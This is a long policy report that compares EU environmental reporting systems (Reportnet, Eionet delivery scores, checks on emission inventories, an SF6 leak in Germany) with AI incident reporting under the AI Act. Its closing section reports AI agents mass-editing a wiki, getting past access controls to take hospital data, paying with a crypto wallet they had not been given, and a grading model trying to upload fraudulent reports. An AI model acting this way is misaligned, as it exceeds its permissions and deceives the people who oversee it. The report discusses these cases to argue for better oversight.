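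When the data are ready, the lead reporter clicks "Release to data collection" and the checks run again. A single error classed as a "blocker" in any table stops the release. If Portugal's file contained a measurement with no station code, and the rules treated this as a blocker, the reporter would get a message, fix the row and try again. If there are no blockers, the system stores a copy of the data and issues a receipt.

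For some data flows, an official called the data custodian then reviews the delivery and marks it "technically accepted" or "correction requested". A delivery that needs correcting stays in the collection in the meantime. The country can submit a new version while reporting is open. The system keeps a history of releases, so an analyst can find out which version of a country's data the EEA had on a particular date.

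### Why the EEA rebuilt Reportnet

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation found that the old Reportnet handled a growing number of data flows without extra resources, but could not always process large amounts of data quickly enough. The evaluators described its infrastructure as "outdated, ageing", but said that the situation had improved during the period and that the problems were partly due to increasingly complex reporting rules.

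The finding about large volumes came from the EEA's own draft plan for Reportnet. The agency wanted a new system, so it had a reason to emphasise the faults of the old one, but the users' complaints were specific. *Requirements Catalogue* (Kampa, 2019) listed what the new system needed, based on interviews and documents from the old one. Staff spent a lot of time updating access rights. The system did not control the order of the steps, so countries departed from the required process. Explanations arrived as Word or PDF attachments, which someone had to read.

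When a country could not supply certain data for its water report, it explained why in a separate document. The automatic checks still flagged the gaps as blocking errors, so staff had to separate the excused gaps from the real mistakes by hand. Kampa's solution was to let countries declare in advance what they would report and have the checks adjust to match.

The parts of the system have stayed much the same, but they work differently:

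| Part | What it does | File-based Reportnet | Reportnet 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation list | Gives the legal duty behind each delivery | Separate database | Details from that database appear beside each data flow |
| Data dictionary | Defines the tables, units and codes | Online code lists, with spreadsheet guidance for air quality | Table definitions inside the system, with web guidance for air quality |
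| Repository | Stores the deliveries | Envelopes of XML files | Database tables, with a copy of each release |
| Quality rules | Find errors | Scripts that read the files | Rules built into the system |
| Feedback | Lets countries and custodians discuss problems | Often separate documents | Messages and a review status inside the system |

The change has been slow. Air quality reporting has until 2027 to move, nine years after the project began. Emission inventories, which are countries' estimates of how much pollution they release, will follow a similar timetable, with a launch planned for early 2027 (Latvala and Marnane 2026, *EEA Updates*). For air quality, the EEA has had to rewrite its quality rules in another programming language, simplify the tables and plan for a revised air quality law at the same time. In its 2025 presentation, the EEA described the move as a chance to correct problems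 caused by the previous transition.

AI authorities have few old files to convert, so they can avoid most of this work if they start with a database. If the Commission instead collects incident reports as PDF or Word files for the first few years, someone will have to extract the data from them later.

### Leaving the data with the countries

Countries could also keep their data on their own servers and let a central computer collect them, which is known as harvesting. In the Porto example, Portugal would publish its checked readings online in an agreed format, and the EEA's software would fetch them. If Portugal corrected a value, the software would fetch the correction on its next run, and nobody would have to upload anything.

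The Reportnet 3.0 project included two feasibility studies, one on harvesting data through INSPIRE, the EU's system for sharing map data, and one on reporting directly into a database. Direct reporting became the core of the new system, while harvesting seems to have progressed much less. The 2019 requirements still included a step for preparing data for "submission or harvesting", but the 2024 manual describes a national reporter loading and releasing the data.

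One likely reason is that harvesting depends on every country publishing its data in the same structure and keeping its server running. INSPIRE was supposed to provide the common structure, but the Commission now wants to give up its power to set the technical rules. Submission also makes responsibility clear, because a named official decides that the data are ready. With harvesting, the EEA could collect a half-finished table, and the country could say it never meant to deliver it.

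Harvesting would let an authority keep AI incident files, which may contain trade secrets or medical details, on its own server while the central computer collected only a few fields, such as the date and type of harm. But a small authority would have to maintain a secure server, and an urgent notice might wait there until the next collection. It would be simpler for the authority's case system to keep the full file and send those few fields automatically, as countries can already do through Reportnet 3.0's connection for other software.

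### The route of an AI incident report

An AI incident report can enter the EU's system through a national authority or the AI Office, although national authorities will not receive compulsory reports until December 2027.

From then on, the Dutch firm in the earlier example would send its report to the Spanish authority. If the incident breached fundamental rights, Article 73 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires the authority to inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. The authority must also notify the Commission.

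For this notice, the article refers to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, which uses the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, now called Safety Gate. A typical Safety Gate notice describes a product, such as a toy or phone charger, the danger and what the authority did about it. Authorities in other countries can then look for the same product in their shops. This could work for a hiring program sold under one name, but it would not reveal that differently named programs run on the same faulty model unless the notice named the model.

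National authorities also record their product investigations in a shared database called ICSMS. A Polish official could look there for a Spanish case about the same program. Like Safety Gate, ICSMS is a database of products, so the official would need to know the product's name to find the case.

Reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go straight to the AI Office, so both routes end at the Commission. The AI Act does not require the Commission to combine the reports in a shared incident database, whereas the 2011 decision on air quality required a shared repository, run by the EEA, with free public access.

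| Link | In law | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system to national authority | Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Draft template; apparently no common online system |
| Provider of a powerful general-purpose model to AI Office | Article 55, in force | Commission template |
| National authority to Commission | Article 73 | Safety Gate, built for product alerts |
| National authority to rights bodies | Article 73 | Apparently no common system |
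| AI Office to national authorities | Clear duty only if one company makes both the model and the system | Apparently no common system |
| One national authority to another | General market surveillance law | ICSMS, built for product investigations |
| EU authorities to the OECD | No duty | None |
| Same number for reports of the same incident | No duty | None |

The EU therefore has most of the legal provisions it needs to get reports to the Commission. It has some software for sharing information about products, but apparently nothing that would let an official in Warsaw search all the EU's AI incident reports.

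### The OECD's stream of news reports

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor takes its information from the news, so it doesn't depend on any of these links. Software looks for articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, groups those about the same event and sorts the events into categories. If 50 newspapers cover one chatbot failure, the monitor should show one event.

Like the EEA's rapid stream, the monitor quickly publishes information that nobody has fully checked. It also covers countries whose laws do not require companies to report. Its weakness is that journalists decide what it includes. A fault that affects a famous company is likely to appear, while a faulty benefits program in a small town may not, and a rise in the number of events could reflect more interest from editors.

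The OECD also receives no later, checked stream of data to correct the news reports. In the Porto example, the corrected reading can replace the early one because both have the same station code and time. A news report about the Spanish care homes and the Spanish authority's file on them would have no number in common. If the authority found that the newspaper had named the wrong company, the correction would reach the OECD only if another journalist wrote about it or someone told the OECD.

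A national authority could still use the monitor to look for incidents that companies had failed to report. If a newspaper described patients harmed by an AI system and the authority had no matching report, it could ask the provider why.

### One fault, three countries, five reports

In the earlier example, a hiring program rejected 640 applicants in Spain in 2028. If the cause was an update to the general-purpose model the program runs on, the same update could also make a Polish firm's credit program wrongly refuse 2,100 loan applications and a Portuguese firm's admissions program wrongly reject 900 students. One fault would then have caused three incidents and harmed 3,640 people.

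Five organisations report the harm. The three firms that sell the programs each tell the authority in the country where it occurred. The Spanish care home chain also tells the Spanish authority, because the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to report serious incidents too. The model company hears from its customers and sends the AI Office a report covering all three countries.

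The national authorities send their reports to the Commission, which now has five reports. The last two columns of the table show identifiers that would let the Commission sort them, but neither identifier exists today in a form that all the authorities use.

| Reported by | Received by | People harmed | Incident number | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hiring software firm | Spanish authority | 640 | ES-2028-41 | M7.2 |
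| Spanish care home chain | Spanish authority | 640 | ES-2028-41 | Unknown |
| Polish credit software firm | Polish authority | 2,100 | PL-2028-17 | M7.2 |
| Portuguese admissions software firm | Portuguese authority | 900 | PT-2028-9 | M7.2 |
| Model company | AI Office | 3,640 | All three | M7.2 |

Without the identifiers, an analyst who counted the rows would find five incidents. Adding up the people would give 7,920, more than twice the true figure, because each person in Spain appears three times and everyone else twice.

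With incident numbers, the two Spanish reports count as one incident. The model company's report lists numbers already in the database, so it adds no new incidents. That leaves three incidents and 3,640 people. The model version then shows that all three involved the same model, which gives investigators a reason to look for a common cause.

If the analyst also added events from the OECD's monitor, the total would rise again. A Spanish story about care homes and a Portuguese one about students would probably appear as two events, since the articles describe different things, and the official count of three would become five.

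### Making the identifiers work

The simplest arrangement would be for the first authority that receives a report to issue an incident number and give it to the company, which would pass it on to its customers and suppliers. If the model company reported first, the AI Office could issue a temporary number and link it to the national ones later. The AI Incident Database already does something similar, giving each incident a number and grouping news reports about it under that number.

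Some companies will forget to quote the number. Software could then suggest matches between reports with the same system, country and dates, and an official could confirm them. The EU's draft template already includes the high-risk system's number in the EU database, which would help to match the two Spanish reports, but that number identifies a product, not an event. The same program could fail twice in Spain for unrelated reasons, and merging those reports automatically would make the count too low. Linking reports would be safer than deleting apparent duplicates, because officials could undo a mistaken link.

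The model version is harder to identify, because a company can update its model without changing the name, and a firm that builds on that model may not know which version it was using. The AI Office would need a list of versions with the dates each was in use, and the model companies would have to keep it up to date.

In Reportnet 3.0, the custodian can load reference tables, such as a list of identifiers from earlier reports, which countries can read but not change. The checks then compare each new delivery with the list. Someone still has to maintain the identifiers. When the EEA prepared the new air quality tables, it found duplicates in several datasets, including the one for sampling points, where instruments take measurements. It concluded in 2025 that it would almost certainly have to clean up the data.

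AI authorities should be more careful than the EEA about which errors block a submission. Rejecting an annual air quality file delays the reporter a little, but a company may have only two days to report a disrupted power grid, and Article 73 lets it send an incomplete report first. A missing model version should therefore produce only a warning on the initial report. On the final report, it could block the submission unless the company explained why it could not identify the version.

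## Countries with unequal resources

Someone in each country has to fill in the fields, answer the error messages and keep the lists up to date. Germany can spread that work over a federal government and 16 states, while Liechtenstein has to do it with about 40,000 inhabitants. Since 1999, the EEA has tracked how well countries deliver their data, so researchers can check whether small or poor countries do worse.

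### How the EEA scores deliveries

Each year the EEA grades its core data flows, a selection of the data flows it uses for its main assessments. The management board agrees the list, which a 2021 review extended from 18 flows to 24, according to ISPRA's *Reporting Flows*. The list now has 23 flows, not all of which are due every year.

The European Environment Agency graded 14 data flows from countries in 2025, according to its *Eionet core data flows 2025*. Four concern water: bathing sites, water quality, water quantity and aquatic life. Three concern nature: protected areas and the six-yearly reports on birds and on habitats. Air quality, greenhouse gases and industrial sites have two flows each, and air pollutant emissions have one.

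Each flow earns between 0 and 4 points for timeliness and quality. The EEA adds up a country's points and divides the total by the maximum possible. An EU country can earn up to 56 points (14 flows times 4), so each point is worth 1.8 percentage points. A missing delivery lowers the score by just over seven percentage points. Germany's 84% and Portugal's 89% differ by only three of the 56 points.

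The 11 non-EU countries in the exercise have shorter lists because the EEA has exempted them from some flows or considers that others do not apply to them.

### Malta's score, step by step

The European Environment Agency's *Eionet priority data flows* (2014) explains how the agency graded countries' data deliveries from May 2013 to April 2014. The scale then ran from –1 to 3, with points awarded as smiley faces. A country got two points for sending usable data on time and a third if the data were complete. A late or seriously incomplete file earned one point, and a missing one usually earned –1. Malta had 13 flows to deliver.

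| Points each | Malta's deliveries | What happened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | National emission ceilings, two greenhouse gas reports, summer ozone, protected areas | Graded as complete and on time | 15 |
| 2 | Air pollutant emissions, industrial pollution | On time, but with some figures or a completeness check missing | 4 |
| 1 | Two air quality reports, rivers, lakes, sea | Air reports more than three months late; water reports lacked nutrient data | 5 |
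| –1 | Groundwater | No delivery | –1 |

Malta scored 23 points out of a possible 39, or 59%, but the EEA published 69%. The difference seems to come from the negative scores. The EEA defines 0% as delivering nothing, and a country that delivered nothing would have scored –1 for every flow. Counting from –1 instead of 0 adds one point per flow to both the score and the maximum, which gives Malta 36 out of 52, or 69%. The same calculation gives the published figures for Kosovo (61%) and Liechtenstein (34%).

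Under this scoring method, a late file earns half marks, which gives a struggling office a reason to send something even after the deadline. Malta lost as many marks for not reporting groundwater data as for sending both air quality reports months late.

The graders also used some discretion. Malta got full marks for a greenhouse gas report that it sent to the United Nations on time but uploaded to the EEA's repository 20 days late. Kosovo received extra credit for its lake data as a "one-time token of appreciation" for sending nutrient figures for the first time.

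### The 2025 results

Eionet publishes provisional scores for 38 countries. The EU median was 88% in 2025. The table compares some of the results with those of earlier years.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| North Macedonia | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Serbia | 100% | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| France | 80% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Germany | 61% | 73% | 75% | 84% |
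| Austria | 89% | 92% | 100% | 79% |
| Montenegro | 69% | 60% | 42% | 78% |
| Malta | 64% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| Türkiye | 50% | 47% | 38% | 38% |
| Liechtenstein | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EU median | 89% | 82% | 88% | 88% |

A few final scores may differ from the provisional ones. For example, the EEA's briefing does not list Slovenia among the countries that reached 90%, although the provisional table gives it 96%.

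One year's score is weak evidence about a country. Serbia scored 100% in Eionet's results for 2021 and 50% in those for 2022, and its administration can hardly have changed that much in a year. Part of the movement comes from changes to the list of graded flows. Between Eionet's 2024 and 2025 exercises, the EEA dropped two flows and added three, including the large six-yearly nature reports. Austria's score fell from 100% to 79%, which is what a country would get with full marks on the 11 flows graded in both years and zero on the three new ones. Small losses spread over many flows could also produce that total.

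Kosovo's 100% needs some care because its list of data flows is shorter. In 2013–14 the European Environment Agency graded it on only nine of the 13 flows. Kosovo scored 61% that year and had fallen to 38% by 2017, according to the agency's *Eionet core data flows 2017* (2018), so a short list does not guarantee a good result. It got full marks on the flows it had to deliver in each of the four years in the table, which is a large improvement.

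The network as a whole has not improved much in the past decade. The mean score was 81% across all 39 countries in 2013–14 and 79.5% across the 38 provisional scores for 2025. The median was 88% in 2013–14 and about 85% in 2025. The EEA's briefing gives 85% as the 2025 "average", but this appears to be the median.

The two exercises differ in several ways. The United Kingdom has left the EEA, and the EEA skipped 2015 while it revised the list and has replaced many of the older flows. It also tightened the criteria over the years before 2014, so a flat score could hide some progress. But the EEA considers the results "largely comparable", and it has still not fully met the 90% target it set itself for 2018.

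### Wealth and size

Wealth does not seem to predict the score. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are among the richest countries in Europe, averaged 53% in 2025, while the six cooperating countries in the western Balkans averaged 79%. Both groups have shortened lists.

The EU countries allow a fairer comparison, because the EEA grades them all on the same 14 data flows. The 13 countries that have joined since 2004 are poorer on average than the 14 older members, but both groups had an average score of 85% in 2025. In 2024, the newer members averaged 86% and the older ones 87%.

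Population does not explain much either. The five most populous EU countries averaged 86% and the six least populous 82.5%, but excluding Malta raises the smaller countries' average to 86%. Slovenia, with about two million people, scored higher than every large country.

However, very small administrations seem to have more trouble keeping their scores high. Liechtenstein scored 97% in 2011 and 34% in 2013. Malta went from 86% in 2008 to 34% in 2010 and back up to 77% in 2012. Large countries' scores can also swing (Germany scored 100% in 2009 and 61% in 2021), but losing two people affects an office of four more than a larger one.

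Malta relies on some of the same people for several Eionet groups. The Environment and Resources Authority's *EIONET* page names one official on five of the expert lists, and one of the two people who represent the focal point on four. If either of them left, Malta would have to find a replacement for several groups at once.

National wealth is also a crude measure of resources, because a rich government can spend very little on reporting. The number of people each country assigns to the core data flows would be a better figure to compare with the scores, but nobody publishes it.

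### What the score leaves out

The score covers only part of what countries send. In 2013–14, 1,024 of the 2,586 deliveries to the EEA were in the graded flows. The rest were made under 80 different reporting obligations and were not graded in this exercise.

The score also measures reporting rather than monitoring. For river data, the 2014 criteria for full marks included figures on aquatic life or an acceptable explanation for their absence, such as having no programme to monitor it. That rule is fair to the officials who compile the file, since they cannot report measurements that nobody took. But it meant two countries could both score the full 3 points when only one monitored the aquatic life in its rivers.

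A high percentage also does not prove that the figures are accurate or show how much work they took to produce. A country that reached 100% by having three people work through Christmas gets the same score as one with an automatic system.

### Why countries lose points

The Commission's 2017 fitness check found that insufficient resources were behind most reporting problems, yet countries' scores do not follow their wealth or size. A more detailed analysis by Sweden's environmental protection agency suggests how both can be true.

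The Swedish agency presented its comparison of core data flow results at a meeting of national data flow coordinators in June 2022. Lotti (2024), Italy's coordinator, summarises the comparison in *Focus on Data Flows*. The reason countries gave most often for losing points was that their national bodies had trouble sharing data with each other. Countries also cited staff shortages and turnover, problems with formats and uploading, and a lack of monitoring data. Some said they did not know why they had lost points.

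The analysis also found that good reporting often depended on one person's expertise, and that scores dropped sharply when staff left. This could explain some of the swings in small countries' scores. It also means that a country with enough total funding can still report poorly after one person resigns.

Italy illustrates the data-sharing problem. Its network has 170 experts and 65 reporters in 46 institutions, including the environment agencies of its regions and autonomous provinces. Lotti says some deadlines leave too little time to check the data, some fall during the Christmas break, and institutions do not always tell him when a reporter changes. Even so, Italy's score rose from 59% in 2005 to 89% in 2025.

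More money would help with some of these problems, for example by paying for a second trained reporter or a better database. But it would not make a ministry of agriculture answer a request from an environment agency that has no authority over it.

### The help that weaker countries get

The EEA and the EU help countries in several ways, but few of them have left evidence of how well they work.

**Pre-accession grants.** Thirteen central and eastern European countries joined the scoring in 2000 as part of Phare, an EU aid programme for countries preparing for membership. Some improved quickly, such as Romania, which rose from 11% in 2005 to 96% in 2008, a year after it joined the EU. But joining also made many of these reports a legal duty, so the grants may not be the cause. Türkiye and Bosnia and Herzegovina have also received pre-accession aid for many years, but scored 38% and 50% in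 2025.

The EEA phased countries into its grading, starting with its 18 original members and adding others in groups until 2011, when Kosovo joined. Cooperating countries also began with fewer data flows. This probably kept newcomers from giving up, since a country that fails 13 tasks in its first year learns little about which to fix first. The results were mixed. Croatia's score rose from 17% in 2005 to 92% in 2010, but Bosnia and Herzegovina's fell from 22% in 2005 to 10% in 2014.

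The effect of topic centres and data managers is easier to see, at least on the completeness of the European dataset. In 2013–14 neither Malta nor Luxembourg sent the requested data on emissions to water, so a data manager filled the gap in the dataset with figures the countries had already reported to an industrial pollution register. The countries got only one point for this, in a category that did not count towards the total score.

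**Prefilled data.** For the same data flow, the EEA let countries answer "no change" for up to two years in a row for factories and sewage works, and up to five years for scattered sources such as farms. This saved work, but it is unknown whether it led any country to report on time.

**Helpdesks.** Some reporters in the Swedish analysis were frustrated by uploading problems and found the EEA's helpdesk hard to reach. The analysis concluded that quick help and clearer error messages would make reports more punctual. This is plausible because a single wrong code can make a file fail on the last day, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

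The national data flow coordinator, introduced in 2021, was supposed to improve data sharing within countries. The EU median was 89% in 2021 and 88% in 2025, so there is no visible gain so far. This may be because many countries had not fully set up the role by mid-2022.

The EEA published the scores in the hope that "friendly competition" would encourage countries. The average rose from 45% in 2000 to 80% in 2010, even though the EEA was admitting new countries that often started with low scores. It has been roughly flat since. Reportnet, new environmental laws and EU enlargement came in the same decade, so publishing the scores can explain only part of the improvement. It probably did help focal points who needed to argue for another member of staff.

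The contribution formulas for non-EU members make membership affordable and fund the EEA, but they provide no money for a country's own offices. There is no reason to expect them to raise the country's score, and Türkiye's result gives no sign that they do.

The strongest evidence is for work the centre does itself, such as filling data gaps from other datasets. The evidence for giving countries money and training is weaker, mostly because nobody recorded how much each country got.

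### National AI authorities in 2026

The inequality in AI oversight is more basic, because many EU countries were late in naming anyone to do it. The AI Act gave them until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law.

In March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The list may have been out of date, because the Commission examined countries' notifications before publishing them. A country could also have chosen an authority without giving it legal powers. The directory kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore separates officially designated authorities from those named only in draft laws.

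According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, a country that misses the deadline for naming an authority risks an infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's highest court. The procedure can force a government to name an authority, but it is a poor way to get that authority staffed. In September 2026, 13 months after the deadline, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described countries as "actively structuring" their arrangements.

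The 2025 study also found that the draft plans split market surveillance among many bodies. This may be sensible, because a medicines agency knows more about hospitals than a telecoms regulator does. But it recreates the problem of getting data from one national body to another, which is where Eionet countries lost the most points. A small country may also have to train AI staff in five offices instead of one.

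#### Staff

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that each country would need between one and 25 full-time staff to supervise compliance, depending on the resources it already had. One person cannot cover their own holidays or illness, or check both a credit program and a medical one. If Malta's only AI specialist resigned, the seven-day deadline for acting on a serious incident report could pass before anyone read it.

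The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, countries must also report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, including whether these are adequate, and the Commission passes the reports to the AI Board. Eionet has never had such reports, since nobody kept accounts of what countries spent on it. However, the Act does not require the Commission to publish them, and outsiders cannot yet compare the 27 authorities. If the figures were published every two years, researchers could eventually test whether larger teams handle incidents better.

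The central bodies are larger. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute said its technical team had more than 100 people. An institute of that size can employ specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons who would have too little to do in a national authority in Latvia. The figures are not directly comparable, because the AI Office's total includes lawyers, economists and administrative staff. The institute also tests models, while much of the Office's work is enforcing the law.

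Resources probably differ more between members of the international network of AI institutes, such as Kenya and the US, than between EU countries, and the network has no common budget to support its smaller members.

#### Help from the centre

The Scientific Panel can have up to 60 independent experts, and market surveillance authorities can ask them for help with enforcement. Under the Act, however, countries may have to pay for the advice. In Eionet, the EEA pays the topic centres, so a country's reporters can use their help without asking a finance ministry first. A fee is a small problem for Germany, but it could stop an authority with two staff and no budget line for outside experts from asking for help.

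The EU testing support structures would be more useful to a small authority, because they could test a suspicious program on its behalf. The Commission has not yet set up an AI equivalent of the topic centres. The EU co-funds four testing facilities, for healthcare, manufacturing, farming and cities, but they mainly serve companies trying out their products.

| Support in Eionet | Evidence that it works | AI counterpart in 2026 |
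|---|---|---|
| Pre-accession grants | Weak; some recipients still score badly | No fund specifically for incident reporting |
| Phased entry | Mixed | Later start for high-risk rules, the same for every country |
| Topic centres | Good for filling gaps in the data | Scientific Panel, possibly for a fee; testing structures not yet in place |
| Prefilled data | Saves work; effect on punctuality unknown | None, though the EU database of high-risk systems could supply some fields |
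| Helpdesk | Reporters ask for a better one | AI Act Service Desk, mainly for companies |
| National data flow coordinator | None visible yet | None |
| Published yearly score | Plausible | None |
| Contribution formulas | None for reporting | Not needed inside the EU, whose budget pays for the AI Office |

The EEA phased countries in, letting weaker ones begin with fewer duties while stronger ones carried on. The EU has instead postponed the high-risk rules for everyone, so all 27 authorities will start at once in December 2027, and the experienced ones will have had no chance to show the others how to handle a report. A voluntary trial in a few countries during 2027 would give the rest an example to copy.

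Some of the smallest administrations may come under the AI Act later. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that the Act was still under scrutiny for inclusion in the European Economic Area agreement, which extends much of the EU's market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the three countries adopt the Act, Liechtenstein will need an authority that can receive and pass on reports about faulty AI systems. Its record with the European Environment Agency suggests that it should not do this alone. It could share staff with a neighbour such as Austria, or the Commission could offer to run the technical side for any authority below a certain size.

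AI authorities could also receive a yearly score. The EEA marks a country down for sending nothing, which makes sense for a yearly file on air quality, but an AI authority may send no incident reports because it had no incidents. A fair score would therefore grade only what the authority controls, such as how many days it took to pass each report to the Commission and whether it filled in the required fields. Every authority could also confirm each year that it had either sent all its reports or received none, which would distinguish a working office with nothing to report from an unstaffed one.

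## Checking, publishing and acting on what is reported

Eionet scores countries on whether they deliver complete files on time, and the checks in Reportnet catch errors such as a missing station code. A country can do well on both and still send wrong figures, because a factory may have released more gas than its owner reported. Detecting this requires comparing the report with evidence from another source.

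### Outside checks on environmental reports

Greenhouse gas reports probably get the closest routine scrutiny. Countries calculate most of these emissions instead of measuring them, by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the average amount of gas released per unit of that activity. For example, a country with a million dairy cows that assumes 120 kilograms of methane per cow each year would report 120,000 tonnes. Together, these calculations make up the country's inventory.

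Experts from other countries review national inventories for the United Nations, and the EU separately reviews its members' figures with the EEA's help. Reviewers check whether the country has counted every source, used the agreed methods and treated earlier years in the same way. If neighbouring countries with similar cows assumed 135 kilograms, the reviewers would ask why the country's assumption was different. If it had no good answer, the EU's reviewers could correct the figure to 135,000 tonnes. Reviewers are less likely to catch false data, because they work mainly from what the country sends them.

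Air quality readings depend heavily on where the instruments stand. EU law requires countries to put some stations where people are exposed to the highest concentrations of pollutants. A roadside station should be within ten metres of the kerb and at least 25 metres from a major junction, with its air inlet normally between 1.5 and 4 metres above the ground. If Porto moved its roadside station to a park, the readings would fall, but the file would still pass the automatic checks.

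Countries must document how they chose each station's site and review the choice from time to time, so they do most of these audits themselves. Residents can also challenge a station's location in court. In 2019, in a case brought by Brussels residents and an environmental group, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts can check whether stations are where the law requires.

Scientists can also estimate emissions by working backwards from the gas in the air. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026) used readings from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, for 2019 to 2024. The researchers started with inventories that show where methane sources are, simulated how the wind would spread the gas, and adjusted the emissions estimates to bring the simulation closer to the satellite readings. Because they could not easily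 calculate a margin of error for each square of the map, they repeated the calculation with two inventories and three sets of assumptions about the surrounding air, and used the spread of the results as a guide to the uncertainty.

This check is not fully independent, because the calculation takes its starting pattern from the kind of inventory it is supposed to test. It also works only for substances that instruments can detect, so satellites cannot be used to check a ministry's account of how it consulted the public.

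### An unreported source in south-west Germany

Over a century, a kilogram of sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), one of the most powerful greenhouse gases known, warms the climate as much as about 24 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2*, the university's station at the Taunus Observatory recorded higher SF₆ concentrations than any other European station in its network. Andreas Engel, who leads the team, found this puzzling, especially because the highest values came with wind from the south.

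The researchers combined data from 22 stations with models of how air moves, and traced the gas to the area around Heilbronn and Bad Wimpfen (Particle.news' *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn*). They estimated emissions there at roughly 30 tonnes a year, which has the same warming effect as about 720,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The chemicals company Solvay, which runs Germany's only SF₆ production plant, in Bad Wimpfen, had reported 56 kilograms for 2023. The estimate for the area is more than 500 times that figure.

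The environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg, the state where the plant is located, said that the analysis could not conclusively attribute the emissions to one facility. Solvay did not confirm a leak, but said it was monitoring the situation and taking measures. But officials who checked the site found SF₆ releases they had not known about. Regulators issued orders to the company, and an environmental group filed a criminal complaint, according to Particle.news' *Solvay Faces Criminal Complaint as Regulators Enforce SF6 Orders at Bad Wimpfen*. The case also exposed a gap in Germany's rules, which limited fluorinated gases as a group and had no separate limit for SF₆.

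Germany's national total was about right even though the inventory had missed a very large source. The German Environment Agency's *F-gases* explains that the total broadly agreed with the figures reported to the United Nations, while the country seems to have overestimated some individual sources for years, so the errors apparently offset each other. An expert who looked only at the total would have found nothing wrong.

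Other countries' totals look worse. Researchers at the University of Vienna compared national reports with atmospheric measurements from 2005 to 2021. No country's reported SF₆ emissions matched the measurements, and some countries had underestimated theirs by more than half, according to Gabriel, writing for the university's climate research hub. These estimates depend on models too, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. But several studies have found a gap since 2010, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. It then took about 15 years to link part of the gap to a particular place in Germany, which shows that air measurements can reveal errors in the reports long before anyone knows which reports are wrong.

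### Checking what AI companies report

Outsiders have also found AI behaviour that a company had not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

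OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident the next day. It had known for weeks but kept the incident secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face hack (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026).

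On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for disclosing cases in which a model does something its developers did not want. The rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It published six reports with the framework, and a month later its disclosure page listed 19 cases.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four cases added in mid-October. In one, a model found a way around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. It had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". All four incidents happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of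 them only in August or September. It discovered the payment, made on 26 June, in September, at least 67 days later.

These reports are valuable because they describe what the models did and how they reasoned, which few outsiders could find out. But OpenAI chooses the cases, writes the descriptions and decides which ones are "critical". Readers cannot calculate an incident rate from the nineteen cases because the page does not show how many tasks the company's agents carried out. A company that has published nothing may have had more incidents than OpenAI, or it may not have looked for them.

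The number of incidents a company counts depends partly on how closely it monitors its agents, just as a city's pollution figures depend partly on where its monitoring stations are. After these incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). It had apparently not monitored all of that traffic before.

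OpenAI's automated checks also failed. An AI model that graded the hospital data task marked some answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the break-in. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that such graders may make misconduct more likely, because a model that cheats undetected still earns its reward. A regulator that used a similar model to check companies' reports could have the same problem.

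| Environmental check | What the checker compares | Closest AI equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of inventories | A country's methods and figures with agreed methods and other countries' figures | The AI Office can request documents and test models, but there is no yearly review by outside experts |
| Audit of station sites | A station's position with the legal criteria | None for how much of their agents' activity companies monitor |
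| Estimates from the air | Reported emissions with the gas in the atmosphere | Researchers searching public websites for traces of agents |

The proposal in the open letter that Uuk summarises would fill part of this gap. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the three policy groups behind the letter. They want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing power use and evaluation results. With enough access, an inspector could compare a company's reported computing power with its data centre records, and a testing team could rerun a sample of the evaluations.

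Incidents are harder to check. When an agent edits a public website, the site's owner controls a record of the edits, which is how the researchers found the wiki posts. But only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot's conversation with one user, so complaints from users may be the only evidence of harm from outside the company.

### Collecting data in Copenhagen, enforcing the law in Brussels

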